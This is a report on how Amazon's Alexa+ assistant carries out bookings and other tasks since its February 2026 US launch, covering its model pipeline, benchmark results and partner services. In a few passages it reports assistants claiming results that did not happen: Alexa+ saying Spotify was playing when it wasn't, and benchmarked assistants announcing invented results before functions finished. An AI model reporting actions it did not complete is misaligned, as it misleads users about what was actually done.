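# How Alexa+ carries out tasks: the agentic features at its US launch in February 2026

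## What Amazon released in February 2026 and what it promised

Alexa+ is Amazon's voice and chat assistant for the home, the phone and the web. It runs on large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can turn a request into words or instructions for other software. Amazon opened Alexa+ to everyone in the United States on 4 February 2026, as the successor to the original Alexa, which had set timers and switched on lights since 2014. The company promoted it as an assistant that could carry out tasks such as booking a table, ordering a car or finding someone to mend the oven. By October 2026, Amazon (2026) reported "hundreds of millions" of customers for what it called the new Alexa experiences.

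### From fixed commands to a language model

The original Alexa matched each spoken request to a function. An Echo, Amazon's smart speaker, sent a recording of the request to Amazon's cloud, where software turned the speech into text and looked for the function that fitted. Each function had an "intent", a label for one thing a user might want, with blanks for the details. Two of the sample requests in Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* fit this pattern. "Play jazz" is a request to play music, with "jazz" in the blank for the genre, and "Add batteries to my shopping list" is a request to add to a list, with "batteries" in the blank for the item.

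Other companies could add functions by writing "skills", the voice equivalent of phone apps. For each skill, a developer had to define the intents in advance and supply sample sentences for each intent. The software allowed for some variation in wording, but when a request matched no intent, Alexa responded with an apology or ran the wrong function. Users also often had to name a skill to use it. Most people used Alexa for simple things, and TechRepublic's *Amazon Expands Alexa+ AI Assistant to All US Users After Yearlong Rollout* (2026) lists the main uses as timers, music, the weather and smart-home devices.

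An LLM takes over the work of matching requests to functions, so nobody has to anticipate the exact wording. The model can interpret loose or half-finished phrasing, use what the person said earlier, and work out which functions the request needs. If someone says "Get us a table somewhere quiet on Friday, around seven," the model has to choose a restaurant, turn "Friday" into a date and find out how many people "us" means. It then writes a tool call, a structured instruction that names a function and fills in its fields, in this case the restaurant, date, time and number of guests. Ordinary software runs that function and passes the request to the reservation company through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. The reservation company's system sends back a confirmation or a refusal, and the model tells the person the result.

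In this report, "agentic" means that the assistant takes steps that change something outside the conversation, such as reserving a restaurant table for Friday, if all goes well. A list of three quiet restaurants would also be useful, but any chatbot can produce one.

When the original Alexa failed to match a request, the user usually found out at once. But an LLM will nearly always produce something plausible, so it can put a wrong date or the wrong branch of a restaurant into the tool call and make a real booking with that mistake. TechRepublic noted the general worry about unpredictable responses and reported that Amazon had added safeguards during the trial period.

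Some of the models come from Amazon's Nova family and others from Anthropic, an AI company in which Amazon had invested $8 billion by early 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

### Announcement, trial and launch

Amazon had talked about a rebuilt Alexa since autumn 2023, and it introduced the assistant as Alexa+ at an event on 26 February 2025. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, opened the event, and its head of devices, Panos Panay, led it. By then Amazon had set the price at about $20 a month, or free for members of Prime, its paid programme of fast delivery, streaming and other benefits.

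Early Access, a trial period, began in March 2025. People could join through a waiting list or by buying one of the newer Echo devices. Alexa+ was free during the trial, with or without Prime. Amazon would not say when this would end, telling Consumer Reports only that Early Access would run "through at least January 2026". That January, Amazon opened Alexa.com, a browser version, to everyone in the trial. Amazon said the site combined information with action, so that a user could plan a week's meals and then have the ingredients added to a grocery cart.

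The launch on 4 February 2026 ended the US trial. It changed who could use Alexa+ and who had to pay, probably more than it changed what the assistant could do. Engadget's *Alexa+ is now available nationwide* and Thurrott's *Alexa+ is Now Generally Available in the US* both described the agentic capabilities as new. They were new compared with the original Alexa, but a reviewer for Fortune (2025) was already trying out Uber and restaurant bookings the previous July.

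### The automatic upgrade

Many Prime members received Alexa+ before the launch without asking for it. On 30 December, PiunikaWeb (2025) reported complaints about a forced upgrade, although Android Authority's *Amazon users now have three ways to access Alexa Plus* (2026) dates the automatic upgrades to mid-January. In a message sent to Echo devices beforehand and printed by Vice, Amazon told members that it would update the devices on their account and that the upgrade "won't require any action from you". Android Authority noted in January that members had not opted in and could not opt out in advance.

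Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ now available for everyone* called the upgrade voluntary on launch day. That is true for members who say "Alexa, upgrade to Alexa+", as Amazon instructed, but it is hard to reconcile with the message in Vice.

Some users complained about features that had worked before. They said that skills no longer ran, smart-home routines needed repair, and the assistant would not read Kindle books aloud. Others, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*, noticed the change only when Alexa's voice or behaviour seemed different. These reports come from Reddit and Facebook, so they establish that the problems occurred but give little evidence of how common they were. They also affect how to interpret the size of Alexa+'s audience, because after January 2026 it included people who had never chosen an assistant that makes bookings.

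The upgrade message gave a command for returning to the original Alexa, "Alexa, exit Alexa+", which users had to say once on each device. According to a later Amazon help page, *Cancel Your Alexa+ Subscription*, the phrase is "End Alexa+", and the device then returns to the original Alexa with Follow-Up Mode on, which keeps it listening briefly after each answer. One member of a household can do this without cancelling the main account holder's subscription. Users cannot deactivate the free chat on the web and in the app.

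### Three ways in, and whether the free one can book

At launch Amazon offered Alexa+ on these terms:

| Way in | Price | Where it works | Limit on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime membership | No extra charge; Prime costs $14.99 a month or $139 a year | Alexa devices, Alexa.com, Alexa app | None |
| Alexa+ subscription without Prime | $19.99 a month | Alexa devices, Alexa.com, Alexa app | None |
| Free chat | Nothing | Alexa.com and Alexa app, by text | A cap that Amazon did not specify |

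The $19.99 subscription in the middle row looks odd, since Prime costs less and includes Alexa+. MacRumors (2026) concluded that the separate subscription made no sense for anyone. GeekWire had a better explanation, which was that the $19.99 price serves mainly to put a value on what Prime members receive for free. Almost every Echo except the first-generation speakers could run Alexa+, as could Fire TV sticks and Fire tablets.

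Whether the free chat can make a booking is less clear. Amazon told Tom's Guide that the free tier would have all the features of the paid one, within usage limits it declined to specify. In its launch post, since revised, Amazon (2026) also says that Alexa+ can "book reservations" however a customer gets access to it. Yet in the same post Amazon uses the phrase "full set of capabilities" only for paying subscribers, and recommends the free chat for quick answers, planning and research. On launch day, Thurrott quoted nearly the same description from Amazon, which did not include bookings.

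The free chat's restriction to text doesn't show whether it can carry out tasks, because a tool call works the same way whether the request is spoken or typed. Amazon says the free chat makes restaurant reservations, and if "all the same features" is accurate, it should also order rides and arrange repairs. Neither Tom's Guide nor Engadget reported trying a booking on it. Someone who needs a ride or a plumber would be unwise to count on the free tier, especially since the size of its cap is unknown.

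Since 19 August 2026, owners of eligible Fire TV devices in the US have been able to use Alexa+ on their televisions without Prime or a paid plan. Alexa+ on an Echo still requires one or the other. TechRepublic's *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free on Fire TV* (2026) describes searching for films and programmes, answering general questions and controlling smart-home devices, but does not mention rides or repairs.

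### What Amazon said the assistant would do

Amazon made its central promise in one sentence of the launch post, which lists what the agentic capabilities are for: ordering a takeaway meal, choosing a restaurant and reserving a table, getting a ride, and arranging services such as home repairs. Amazon revised the post on 1 September 2026, according to its own note to describe the tiers better, so the current text may not reflect what the company said in February. The list seems to be unchanged, since AppleInsider gave the same one on launch day, in the same order and almost in Amazon's wording.

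Ordering a ride is the most straightforward promise and the easiest to check, because customers can see within minutes whether a car comes. The launch post does not name a company, but Amazon says in a running list of features that customers can "order an Uber" with Alexa+.

Amazon promised more for home repairs when it announced Alexa+ than when it launched it. In the announcement, Amazon (2025) used the example of a broken oven. Alexa+ would navigate the web, use Thumbtack, an online marketplace for local tradespeople, to find a suitable repairer, log in, arrange the visit and report back when it had finished, with "no need to supervise or intervene". In the launch post, Amazon says only that customers can "schedule services like home repairs", which would be true even if the user had to answer questions and approve each step. Amazon updated the announcement in July 2026, five months after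 the launch, but the oven passage still says that Alexa+ "will be able to" do all this. That may be an editor's oversight, but it is still a reason to treat the unsupervised repair as only an announcement until someone shows it working.

Proactive help is the vaguest of the promises. In the announcement, Amazon gave two examples, both suggestions that the user would still have to act on. Alexa+ might suggest leaving early for work when traffic is heavy, or mention that a gift the user wanted is on sale. The launch post comes a little closer to action. Alexa+ can add the dates from a school schedule to the family calendar, once a parent has emailed it the schedule. It can also use Ring cameras to detect unusual patterns, but it only alerts the household. None of these examples shows Alexa+ noticing a need, making a purchase or a booking to meet it, and telling the user afterwards. The oven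 repair would run "behind the scenes", but only after someone had asked for it.

The remaining claim, that Alexa+ can handle several requests, covers two different abilities. TechRepublic wrote of "complex, multi-step requests". A multi-step request has one goal but takes several actions, like the oven repair, which involves finding a tradesperson, logging in and choosing a time. Several requests in one conversation have separate goals, and the assistant has to keep them apart while carrying details from one to the next. Techlicious, reporting from the 2025 event, gave an example of this second ability in which Alexa+ handled a restaurant reservation, an Uber and a confirmation text in one sequence. The assistant has to send the car to the restaurant it has just booked, in time for the reservation, and put the right time in the text.

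In the launch post, Amazon promised that Alexa+ could handle "complex tasks" and hold conversations that run for days, because it remembers the context. Amazon did not say in that post that a person could ask it to book a table, order a car and send a message in a single request and get all three done. An assistant could manage long conversations but fail at combined requests, or the reverse.

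## How a spoken request becomes one action or several

Even a single restaurant booking takes Alexa+ several steps. Sai Rupanagudi, who leads the product team for Alexa's AI, and Luu Tran, an engineer on Alexa+, described those steps in December 2025 at re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon's cloud business, AWS. Their talk was far more detailed than Amazon's announcements. The transcript, Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, is machine-generated, so it may contain small wording errors.

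### From the wake word to the reply

As soon as an Echo detects the word "Alexa", the system looks up the device, its time zone and the account it belongs to. Speech recognition turns the request that follows into text, and the system adds any background the request seems to need, such as a list of the lights in the house.

The LLM then picks an "expert", Amazon's word for a group of systems, capabilities, APIs and instructions that together handle one type of task. Tran's example came from Rupanagudi, who had asked Alexa+ to let him know if nobody had fed his dog Daisy by noon. A reminder, notification or calendar expert might each be able to do this, and the model has to choose one. Tran thought this was probably the most important and most difficult step, because the system can hardly recover from a mistake here. Every later choice is among the functions that the chosen expert offers.

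Next, the model selects one of the expert's APIs and fills in its parameters, the fields the API needs. For a reminder, these include the time, the condition, how often it repeats, the recipient and the message. Some values are in the request, like "noon", but the system has to find the others, such as which camera points at the food bowl.

A Consumer Reports reviewer seems to have run into trouble at this stage. *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon's Assistant Desperately Needed* describes how he ordered an Uber and found that Alexa+ had both his home address and the destination wrong. When he asked Alexa+ for his home address, it gave the right one, so the correct address was available but apparently never reached the ride request.

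Once the fields are full, the system makes the call and the model writes the reply, which can be wrong too. The reporter Jason Del Rey (2025) wrote in *Is a 'pretty good' Alexa+ good enough to pull off a comeback* that Alexa+ told him Spotify was playing when it wasn't. Tran's example of how this can happen is a model that invents 67 speakers for a house that has five, then reports that music is playing on one that doesn't exist. To prevent this, Amazon gives the model the real list of devices.

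But too much background can make the model less accurate. Early on, the engineers gave the model sample requests with the matching API calls, and added another sample whenever they found a bug. To their surprise, accuracy fell. The samples sometimes contradicted each other, and an overloaded prompt made the model more likely to miss important instructions. A list of lights helps with "turn on the lights" but makes mistakes more likely with "play some music". Tran compared the work to squeezing a balloon, because fixing one kind of request caused errors in another. The team eventually removed many of the samples and redesigned the APIs so that each API's purpose was clear without them.

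### Which model does the work

Amazon said in a February 2025 technical post that a routing system matches each request with the best model for it, from a set that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Both run on Bedrock, the AWS service through which companies use AI models. Anthropic's *Claude and Alexa+* confirms the arrangement. According to Tran, Bedrock made it easy to swap models while Alexa+ was running.

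Some requests, such as "Alexa, stop," don't need an LLM. Neither does a question about a child's school schedule that a parent has emailed to Alexa+ as a PDF. An LLM could answer it, but putting the document in the prompt would take time, and Amazon found that a smaller, purpose-built model worked just as well.

Claude's share of the work has been disputed since the announcement. Sources told CNBC that Claude handled most of the complex tasks, in a story that NBC Miami ran as *Amazon's most powerful new Alexa features being powered by Anthropic's AI*. Amazon called this false. Its spokesperson said that Nova had handled more than 70% of conversations over the previous four weeks, "including complex requests", according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Denies Anthropic AI Is Powering Advanced Alexa Capabilities*. The sources' claim and the 70% figure could both be true if most conversations were simple,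 because Nova could then handle 70% of them while Claude handled most of the complex ones. The figure also dates from before Early Access.

Since then the main pressure has been cost. Business Insider obtained internal documents from late 2025 and early 2026 that show Amazon moving requests from Claude to its own models, storing answers for reuse and relying more on fixed responses, according to TechNews' *亞馬遜重整 Alexa+ 架構，逐漸用自家模型取代 Anthropic Claude 以壓低 AI 支出* (2026). The move to Amazon's own models was evidently not complete by June 2026, when The Next Web's *Amazon seeks cheaper AI alternatives as Anthropic shifts to token-based pricing* (2026) still described Alexa as heavily reliant on Claude. Under a new contract, Amazon will pay Anthropic from 2027 by the amount of text the models process, so each extra step Claude performs will add to the bill.

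### Speed against accuracy

People will wait a few seconds for a chatbot to type an answer, but they expect a light to come on at once. Rupanagudi said that Alexa+ has to acknowledge even a complicated request within a couple of seconds. The most accurate way to use an LLM often takes longer than that.

The main reason is that an LLM takes much longer to generate text than to process it as input. It handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Tran said that with Amazon's models each output token took orders of magnitude longer than an input token. This rules out having the model write out its reasoning before it acts, a popular way to improve accuracy. Amazon's engineers found the written reasoning useful for debugging, but Tran advised against leaving it on in a live system.

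To save time, Alexa+ can also make unrelated API calls simultaneously and begin choosing an expert while the user is still talking. It stores the model's work on the parts of the prompt that never change, so it doesn't have to reprocess them for each request. The engineers shortened the prompts too, for example by replacing long identification codes with short ones and restoring the originals afterwards.

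A riskier technique is speculative execution. A small, fast model predicts which expert or API the request needs, and the system acts on that prediction while a larger, slower model makes its own. If the two match, Alexa+ has saved time. If they differ, the system discards the first result and follows the larger model's prediction. Tran added the condition that a wrong early call must be harmless or easy to undo. By that rule, Alexa+ could look up available restaurant tables based on the small model's prediction, but should wait for the larger model before reserving one.

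The engineers made the biggest gain by merging sequences of small API calls into single larger ones, which left the model with fewer decisions to make. For example, one function that finds and books a table could replace three that search, check the time and reserve. This probably improves accuracy as well as speed, because the model has fewer chances to make a mistake.

Amazon has said much more about its methods than about its results. In the February 2025 post and the re:Invent talk, it gave no accuracy figure for any of the steps and no list of experts. Tran said only that the system uses "a combination of techniques" to pick a model. Amazon also did not explain what Alexa+ does when the first action in a series succeeds and the second fails, such as when it reserves a table for dinner but cannot book a car.

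### Three meanings of "several requests"

Alexa+ has to handle requests quite differently depending on whether they are unrelated, build on an earlier part of the conversation, or need each other's results.

With Alexa+, a Consumer Reports reviewer could turn on the kitchen lights, set the thermostat to 72 degrees and open the blinds with one request. The original Alexa needed three separate commands, and he had to say "Alexa" before each one. None of these actions depends on the others, so if the blinds jam, the lights should still come on.

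Amazon's Panos Panay gave Del Rey an example that sounds more complicated, in which he asks Alexa+ to start dimming the lights every night at 8:30 and then lock the doors. Panay counted four commands in this request and said it would previously have taken at least a dozen and a half steps in the Alexa app. It isn't obvious which four he meant, since the only actions are dimming and locking, and the rest sets the schedule and the order. The word "then" puts the locking after the dimming, but Alexa+ needs no information from the lights to lock the doors, so it could lock them even if the dimming failed.

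Alexa+ has to remember the conversation to handle follow-up requests, because people leave out what they have already said. Del Rey spent about four minutes talking with it to find the cheapest soccer tickets at a nearby stadium, and it worked quite well. In other conversations, he had to say "Alexa" again after an ordinary pause because the device had stopped listening before he finished his sentence.

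The technology reviewer David Pogue had more trouble in the summer of 2026, when he ordered from a Thai restaurant by voice. He recounts in *Alexa+ is a buggy embarrassment* that Alexa+ told him the restaurant delivered through both Grubhub and Uber Eats. He answered "Grubhub" four times, and each time Alexa+ repeated that both were available. Twice it also said it would use Grubhub, so it had evidently recognised the word. The most likely explanation is that his choice never reached the part of the system that places the order.

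In a chain of dependent actions, Alexa+ needs the result of one call before it can make the next. Amazon said in February 2025 that it had enabled its models to "string together multiple such calls in a row". In its example, a user asks for a lunch reservation at a favourite restaurant and a text to a friend about the plan. Alexa+ would book the table first, and if no table is free, it should not send the text.

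In the summer of 2026, Alexa+ could not do the second half of this, because it could not send texts. Pogue found a suggestion to text a friend about a concert on Amazon's list of things to try, but he heard that the feature was "coming soon". It is unclear whether it has arrived since. Amazon's overview of Alexa+, updated on 21 July 2026, does not list text messages among the things Alexa+ can do. The demonstration that Techlicious described from the 2025 launch event also ended with a text.

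### The arithmetic of chains

Suppose a task takes five steps, and each step succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all five succeed is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. An assistant that seems reliable on single commands would then fail at nearly one in four of these longer tasks.

| Success rate of each step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
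| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Real steps are rarely independent. If Alexa+ mishears the name of a restaurant, the search, the booking and the text to a friend will all be wrong. As long as each step still succeeds 95% of the time, this overlap raises the overall success rate above 77%, because the failures fall on fewer tasks. The rate would be 95% if all five steps always failed together and 75% if no two failures ever fell on the same task, so 77% is close to the worst case.

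More seriously, a 95% success rate measured on single commands may not hold in a longer request, because the model has more to keep track of and each step may become harder.

Retries can help a lot. If the system notices every failure and tries again once, with the same 95% chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and a chain of five succeeds nearly 99% of the time. But this works only for failures the system can detect, such as those that produce an error message from the reservation company. A booking for the wrong Friday would go unnoticed because it is reported as a success. Retrying may also reserve a second table if the first booking went through and only the confirmation got lost.

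Asking the user to confirm catches some of the errors that retries miss. Alexa+ doesn't have to ask at every step, because the steps before the final call, such as searching or choosing a time, do no harm. Pogue, for example, had to approve his Uber before Alexa+ ordered it. If Alexa+ reads the details back once, just before booking, and the user corrects four-fifths of the failures, the success rate of the five-step task would rise from 77% to about 95%. Confirming takes a few seconds, makes the task less convenient, and works only if the user listens.

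### Changing one's mind

People often correct themselves mid-sentence or add to a request while the assistant is already working on it. In 2026, two groups of researchers measured how voice assistants handle this. Neither group tested Alexa+, and both used simulated services instead of real companies, so their results indicate where such systems tend to fail but not how often Alexa+ fails.

In April, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), at National Taiwan University and the chipmaker NVIDIA, published *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3*, a test that uses 100 recordings of natural speech, including pauses and false starts. "Full-duplex" means that the assistant can listen and talk at the same time. In the recordings, 12 speakers make requests such as finding a flight, changing a payment account or exchanging an online order. The researchers played the recordings to six systems. Five process speech directly: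 OpenAI's GPT-Realtime, two versions of Google's Gemini Live, xAI's Grok and the open-weight Ultravox. The sixth is a "cascaded" system, in which one program turns the speech into text, a language model (GPT-4o) decides what to do, and a third program speaks the answer.

A system passed only if it called exactly the expected functions and filled in every field correctly:

| System | One call | Two calls | Several calls, with conflicting demands | Self-corrections |
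|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 75% | 59% | 43% | 59% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 69% | 59% | 30% | 35% |
| Gemini Live 2.5 | 67% | 50% | 27% | 47% |
| Cascaded | 64% | 44% | 23% | 18% |
| Grok | 58% | 47% | 20% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 56% | 38% | 27% | 35% |

Pass rates in the first three columns fall about as much as they would if each call succeeded or failed independently. GPT-Realtime passed 75% of the one-call tests, so on that assumption it would pass 56% of tests with two calls and 42% of tests with three. It passed 59% and 43%. The close match may be partly luck, since the hardest tests also contained conflicting demands. The subject of a request made an even bigger difference than the number of calls. GPT-Realtime passed 96% of the finance tests but only 31% of those about housing.

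The self-correction scores seem to come from 17 recordings, so a single recording moves a score by about six points. Still, the individual cases show how the mistakes arise. In one, the speaker asked for a flight to Rome on 1 June, then changed the city to Milan and the date to 3 June. Only GPT-Realtime got everything right. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome more than two seconds before the speaker finished. The cascaded system also searched for Rome, because its speech recognition had finalized the text before the correction came.

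Both problems could affect Alexa+, because it also starts work before the user has finished speaking and, by Rupanagudi's description, recognises the speech before the model interprets it, as the cascaded system does. Amazon's rule about harmless early calls should limit the damage, since an unnecessary search for Rome does no harm as long as Alexa+ searches again for Milan.

Lin and colleagues also found that Gemini Live 3.1, the fastest of the six, gave no spoken reply in 22 of the 100 tests. In 86% of those cases it had still called functions. A user who hears no answer will probably repeat the request, which could lead to a double booking.

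In November, a team at the Chinese technology company Tencent (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer systems on a different kind of change. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, a simulated user makes five requests at once and then, while the assistant is working on them, adds a sixth, withdraws one or asks for one of the results first. The simulated services took 5 to 60 seconds to respond, which left the user time to interrupt. The team tested OpenAI's GPT Live 1.0, Realtime 1.5 and Realtime 2, xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live. Realtime 1.5 is the model that led the earlier test under the name GPT-Realtime.

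When the user changed nothing, the five assistants obtained and reported every result in 80% of cases on average. That fell to 74% when the user withdrew a request, 68% when the user changed the priority and 59% when the user added a request. The assistants usually dealt with the new request. Gemini, Grok and Realtime 1.5 reported the added result every time, but in a quarter to half of those cases they left out at least one other result the user needed.

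The best assistant, Realtime 1.5, reported everything in 75 to 80% of cases for each type of change on its own. Its headline figure in the paper by He and colleagues is only 55%, presumably because this counts only the scenarios in which it handled all three types.

When a user withdrew a request, GPT Live 1.0 left out the unwanted result in only 40% of cases. In this test, that led at worst to unnecessary talk, but a real assistant might already have made a booking that it would then have to cancel, perhaps for a fee. Worse, Grok and Gemini sometimes announced invented results after a request changed, in some cases before the function had finished running.

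The test also suggests that each step gets harder in a longer request. With a single function to call, the assistants got the call right at the first attempt in 97 to 100% of cases. With five or six, they got every call right in only 64 to 89%. Each of the five assistants did worse than its single-call rate would imply if the calls were independent. He and colleagues noticed that the assistants asked more clarifying questions when they had several calls to make, sometimes asking the user to spell out a value. So multiplying the success rates of the individual steps may be too optimistic for long requests, even though it fits GPT-Realtime's results in the earlier test.

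### Moonraker

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about Moonraker, an unreleased project meant to let Alexa complete several linked actions from one request. The Next Web's *Amazon's secret 'Moonraker' project pushes Alexa into the AI-agent race* gives the example "book me a ride and text my friend". Amazon had used a very similar example, the lunch and the text message, in February 2025, when it presented chained calls as something its new system could already do.

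Android Authority's *Amazon's next Alexa upgrade could handle complex tasks* (2026) reports that Moonraker can complete connected tasks from one request, "unlike Alexa Plus". This contrast is too sweeping for commands within the home, since Consumer Reports had already operated lights, a thermostat and blinds with one sentence. It does fit Pogue's experience with actions that involve several outside companies. Amazon may well have had chained calls working in its laboratories in early 2025, but the leaked plans suggest that it did not consider the problem solved for customers.

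A planning document from early 2026 described Moonraker as the "highest cost" new initiative within Alexa+ and projected that it would need more than $100 million that year for GPUs, the chips that run AI models. The document also raised the possibility of delaying the project or scaling it back. Amazon had arranged for hundreds of GPUs, and its engineers tested Moonraker with one of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, even though the company was trying to use Anthropic less elsewhere in Alexa+.

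Amazon declined to comment and had not announced Moonraker when the reports appeared in July. Moonraker's status since then is unclear. Amazon could release the feature gradually or under another name, in which case the first sign might be that Alexa+ can book lunch and text a friend about it.

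## Which outside services Alexa+ can use and how they connect

To book a table, a taxi or a plumber, Alexa+ depends on another company that has connected its service to Amazon's. When Amazon announced the assistant in February 2025, it offered companies three software development kits (SDKs), which are sets of tools and code for building this connection. According to *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025), one connects Alexa+ to the company's API, another to its website, and the third to the company's own AI agent.

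### Three ways to connect

The Action SDK lets Alexa+ call a partner's API, so it suits companies with APIs that outsiders can use. In Yoshitake's example, Alexa+ would tell a fan when an artist's tickets went on sale on Ticketmaster or dropped to a chosen price, and could then buy them. Amazon wanted to start with reservations for dining and entertainment, home services, and local activities and events.

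An API usually returns a clear answer, so Alexa+ can tell the user if the partner's system is down or has no table free at seven. But the details of a request can still be wrong when the connection works, as the addresses were in the Consumer Reports reviewer's Uber order.

The Web Action SDK is for companies without such an API. The partner uses a "low-code" tool, which requires little programming, to define the tasks customers can complete on its existing website and the steps for each. Alexa+ then operates the site for the customer. Yoshitake's example was finding a highly rated plumber who is free at the weekend, scheduling the repair and paying if necessary.

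When a partner defines the steps in advance, Alexa+ has less to decide than Amazon's term "self-directed" navigation suggests. Amazon didn't explain how far Alexa+ could depart from those steps when a page didn't look as expected. Unexpected pages are the obvious weak point, because companies design websites for people and change them often. A new pop-up or an extra login check could stop a workflow that worked the day before. It can also be hard to tell from a web page whether a booking went through.

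Thumbtack, the marketplace for tradespeople, was Amazon's main example of this route. Its chief executive, Marco Zappacosta, said the company used both its own partner platform and Alexa's "AI website orchestration", and that this brought the service to market sooner. So Thumbtack seems to connect both ways, and it is unclear which parts of a booking go through the website.

With the Multi-Agent SDK, the partner supplies an agent that specialises in one subject. Alexa+ passes the request to that agent and coordinates the exchange. The agent carries out the request and can keep its own personality and way of talking. Amazon was working with Suno, whose agent generates music, and had itself built a maths tutor using APIs from the calculation software company Wolfram. Amazon offered the SDK only as a preview.

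When Alexa+ passes a request to another AI system, it may leave out a detail or be unable to check whether the answer is right. This matters little for a birthday song, but it would matter more for an agent that handled money or travel.

Music services and smart-home devices didn't need any of the three. Amazon rebuilt its side of those connections and let companies such as Spotify keep their existing interfaces. Developers of other skills had to fill in a form for Amazon to consider their skills for Alexa+. This requirement may explain some of the complaints that skills no longer ran after the automatic upgrade.

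### Which services were live at launch

Customers could not necessarily use a company's service when Amazon named the company as a partner. Yoshitake wrote in February 2025 that OpenTable, Grubhub, Yelp, Tripadvisor, Viator and Fodor's were "already using these tools", but Grubhub did not become available to Alexa+ customers until 13 months later.

Around the end of 2025, Consumer Reports looked at the Alexa+ Store, a directory of connected services in the Alexa app, and found five outside services that customers could use: Fodor's, OpenTable, Thumbtack, Ticketmaster and Uber. The store also offered Alexa Emergency Assist, Amazon's own paid service. It listed many more as coming soon, including Grubhub and the cinema ticket seller Fandango.

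The table below shows how strong the evidence is for each service. "API, probably" means that Amazon has not said how Alexa+ connects to the service, but its current tools for that type of service connect to the partner's API.

| Service | Task | Route | Announced | First evidence that it worked in the US | Live on 4 February 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Rides | Unknown | February 2025 | July 2025: Del Rey ordered a ride | Yes |
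| OpenTable | Restaurant tables | API, probably | February 2025 | Late 2025: Consumer Reports booked a table | Yes |
| Thumbtack | Home repairs | Website, at least in part | February 2025 | Late 2025: available in the store | Yes, according to the store |
| Ticketmaster | Event tickets and alerts | API | February 2025 | Late 2025: available in the store | Yes, but purchases unconfirmed |
| Fodor's | Travel advice | Unknown | February 2025 | Late 2025: available in the store | Yes, according to the store |
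| Suno | Generated songs | Partner's agent | February 2025 | December 2025: press report of an existing service | Probably |
| Vagaro | Salon and spa appointments | API, probably | February 2025 | December 2025: Amazon cited customer use | Probably |
| Grubhub | Takeaway meals | API, probably | February 2025 | 31 March 2026: Amazon released it | No |
| Uber Eats | Takeaway meals | API, probably | February 2025 | 31 March 2026: Amazon released it | No |
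| Yelp | Finding and booking home services | Unknown | February 2025, again in December | None confirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Angi | Quotes for home services | Unknown | December 2025 | None: still "upcoming" in August 2026 | No |
| Square | Beauty and wellness appointments | Unknown | December 2025 | None: still in development in July 2026 | Probably not |
| Expedia | Hotels | Unknown | December 2025 | None confirmed | Probably not |

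Reviewers had therefore used only two of the 13 services, Uber and OpenTable, to complete a task before the launch. The December 2025 TechCrunch article *Amazon's AI assistant Alexa+ now works with Angi, Expedia, Square, and Yelp* lists Suno among the existing integrations. Vagaro is missing from that list and from the one in Consumer Reports, but according to PPC Land, Amazon said the same month that Vagaro and Thumbtack had seen "strong customer engagement".

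The headline of the TechCrunch article was premature. Amazon had announced on 23 December that integrations with Angi, Expedia, Square and Yelp would launch "throughout 2026", and the article itself gives 2026 as the starting date. On launch day, *Alexa+, Amazon's AI assistant, is now available to everyone in the U.S* (Perez, 2026) listed the same four alongside Uber and OpenTable as services that "will allow" Alexa+ to perform more complex tasks, so readers could easily have concluded that all six were ready.

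At least one of the four, Angi, had still not arrived by 12 August 2026, when its press release referred to its "upcoming availability" in Alexa+ (Angi, 2026). Square had probably not arrived by July either. That month, eCommerceNews described ChatGPT and Claude as the first live integrations of a new Square service and Alexa+ as still in development. But that service started with restaurants, according to destinationCRM's *Square Introduces ChatGPT and Claude Integrations*, so the reports don't quite rule out an earlier release of salon appointments.

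The best evidence on Expedia's status is Skift's *Alexa Plus Learned to Order Pizza. Travel Booking Is Next*, which treated travel booking as still to come when food ordering began. Yelp's status is the least clear. It had worked with the original Alexa for years, so Alexa+ may have used its reviews on launch day, but it is unconfirmed whether customers could book a tradesperson through Yelp.

Ticketmaster was available, but it is uncertain what customers could do with it. Yoshitake had promised that they would be able to buy tickets through it. Amazon's overview of Alexa+, as revised in July 2026, mentions Ticketmaster only for reminders when tickets go on sale. Amazon's help page *About Ticketing with Alexa+* explains how to book seats but doesn't name a seller. Del Rey's search for soccer tickets went well, but he didn't buy any.

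### Takeaway meals arrived later

Amazon's launch-day list of tasks began with ordering a takeaway meal, but neither of the two food partners it had named was available until 31 March, according to Android Authority's *Alexa Plus is ready for your laziest night in* (2026). Unless Amazon had another supplier it didn't mention, customers couldn't order takeaway through Alexa+ until almost eight weeks after launch.

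The feature was then available only on newer Echo Show 8 devices and larger models, which have screens. After linking a Grubhub or Uber Eats account, a customer can ask for Italian food, choose a restaurant and build the order in one conversation. Amazon designed the ordering to work like talking to a waiter, so the customer can change an item or ask to see the desserts halfway through. The screen shows each change as it happens, and Alexa+ speaks only when the customer has a question or needs help.

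If someone asks for a "meat lovers pizza" and the menu has nothing by that name, Alexa+ picks the most similar item. This saves time but may put the wrong pizza in the cart. The customer can check the items, their prices and the total on the screen before paying, which is probably one reason Amazon didn't release the feature on speakers without a screen.

### The Category SDK

By July 2026 Amazon had reorganised its tools for partners. Its *Build for Alexa+* page presents a Category SDK, an MCP toolkit and a toolkit for smart-home devices. The page mentions neither the Web Action SDK nor the Multi-Agent SDK, and it is unclear whether Amazon has dropped them or still offers them privately. Amazon now calls a connected service an "add-on".

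The Category SDK covers six types of service: restaurant reservations, food ordering, home services, local booking, ticketing and ride booking. For each of these, Amazon has already built the conversation, the screens, and the links to its calendar and payment systems. A restaurant company, for example, has to provide the available tables and accept the reservation, but it doesn't have to program Alexa+ to ask how many people are coming.

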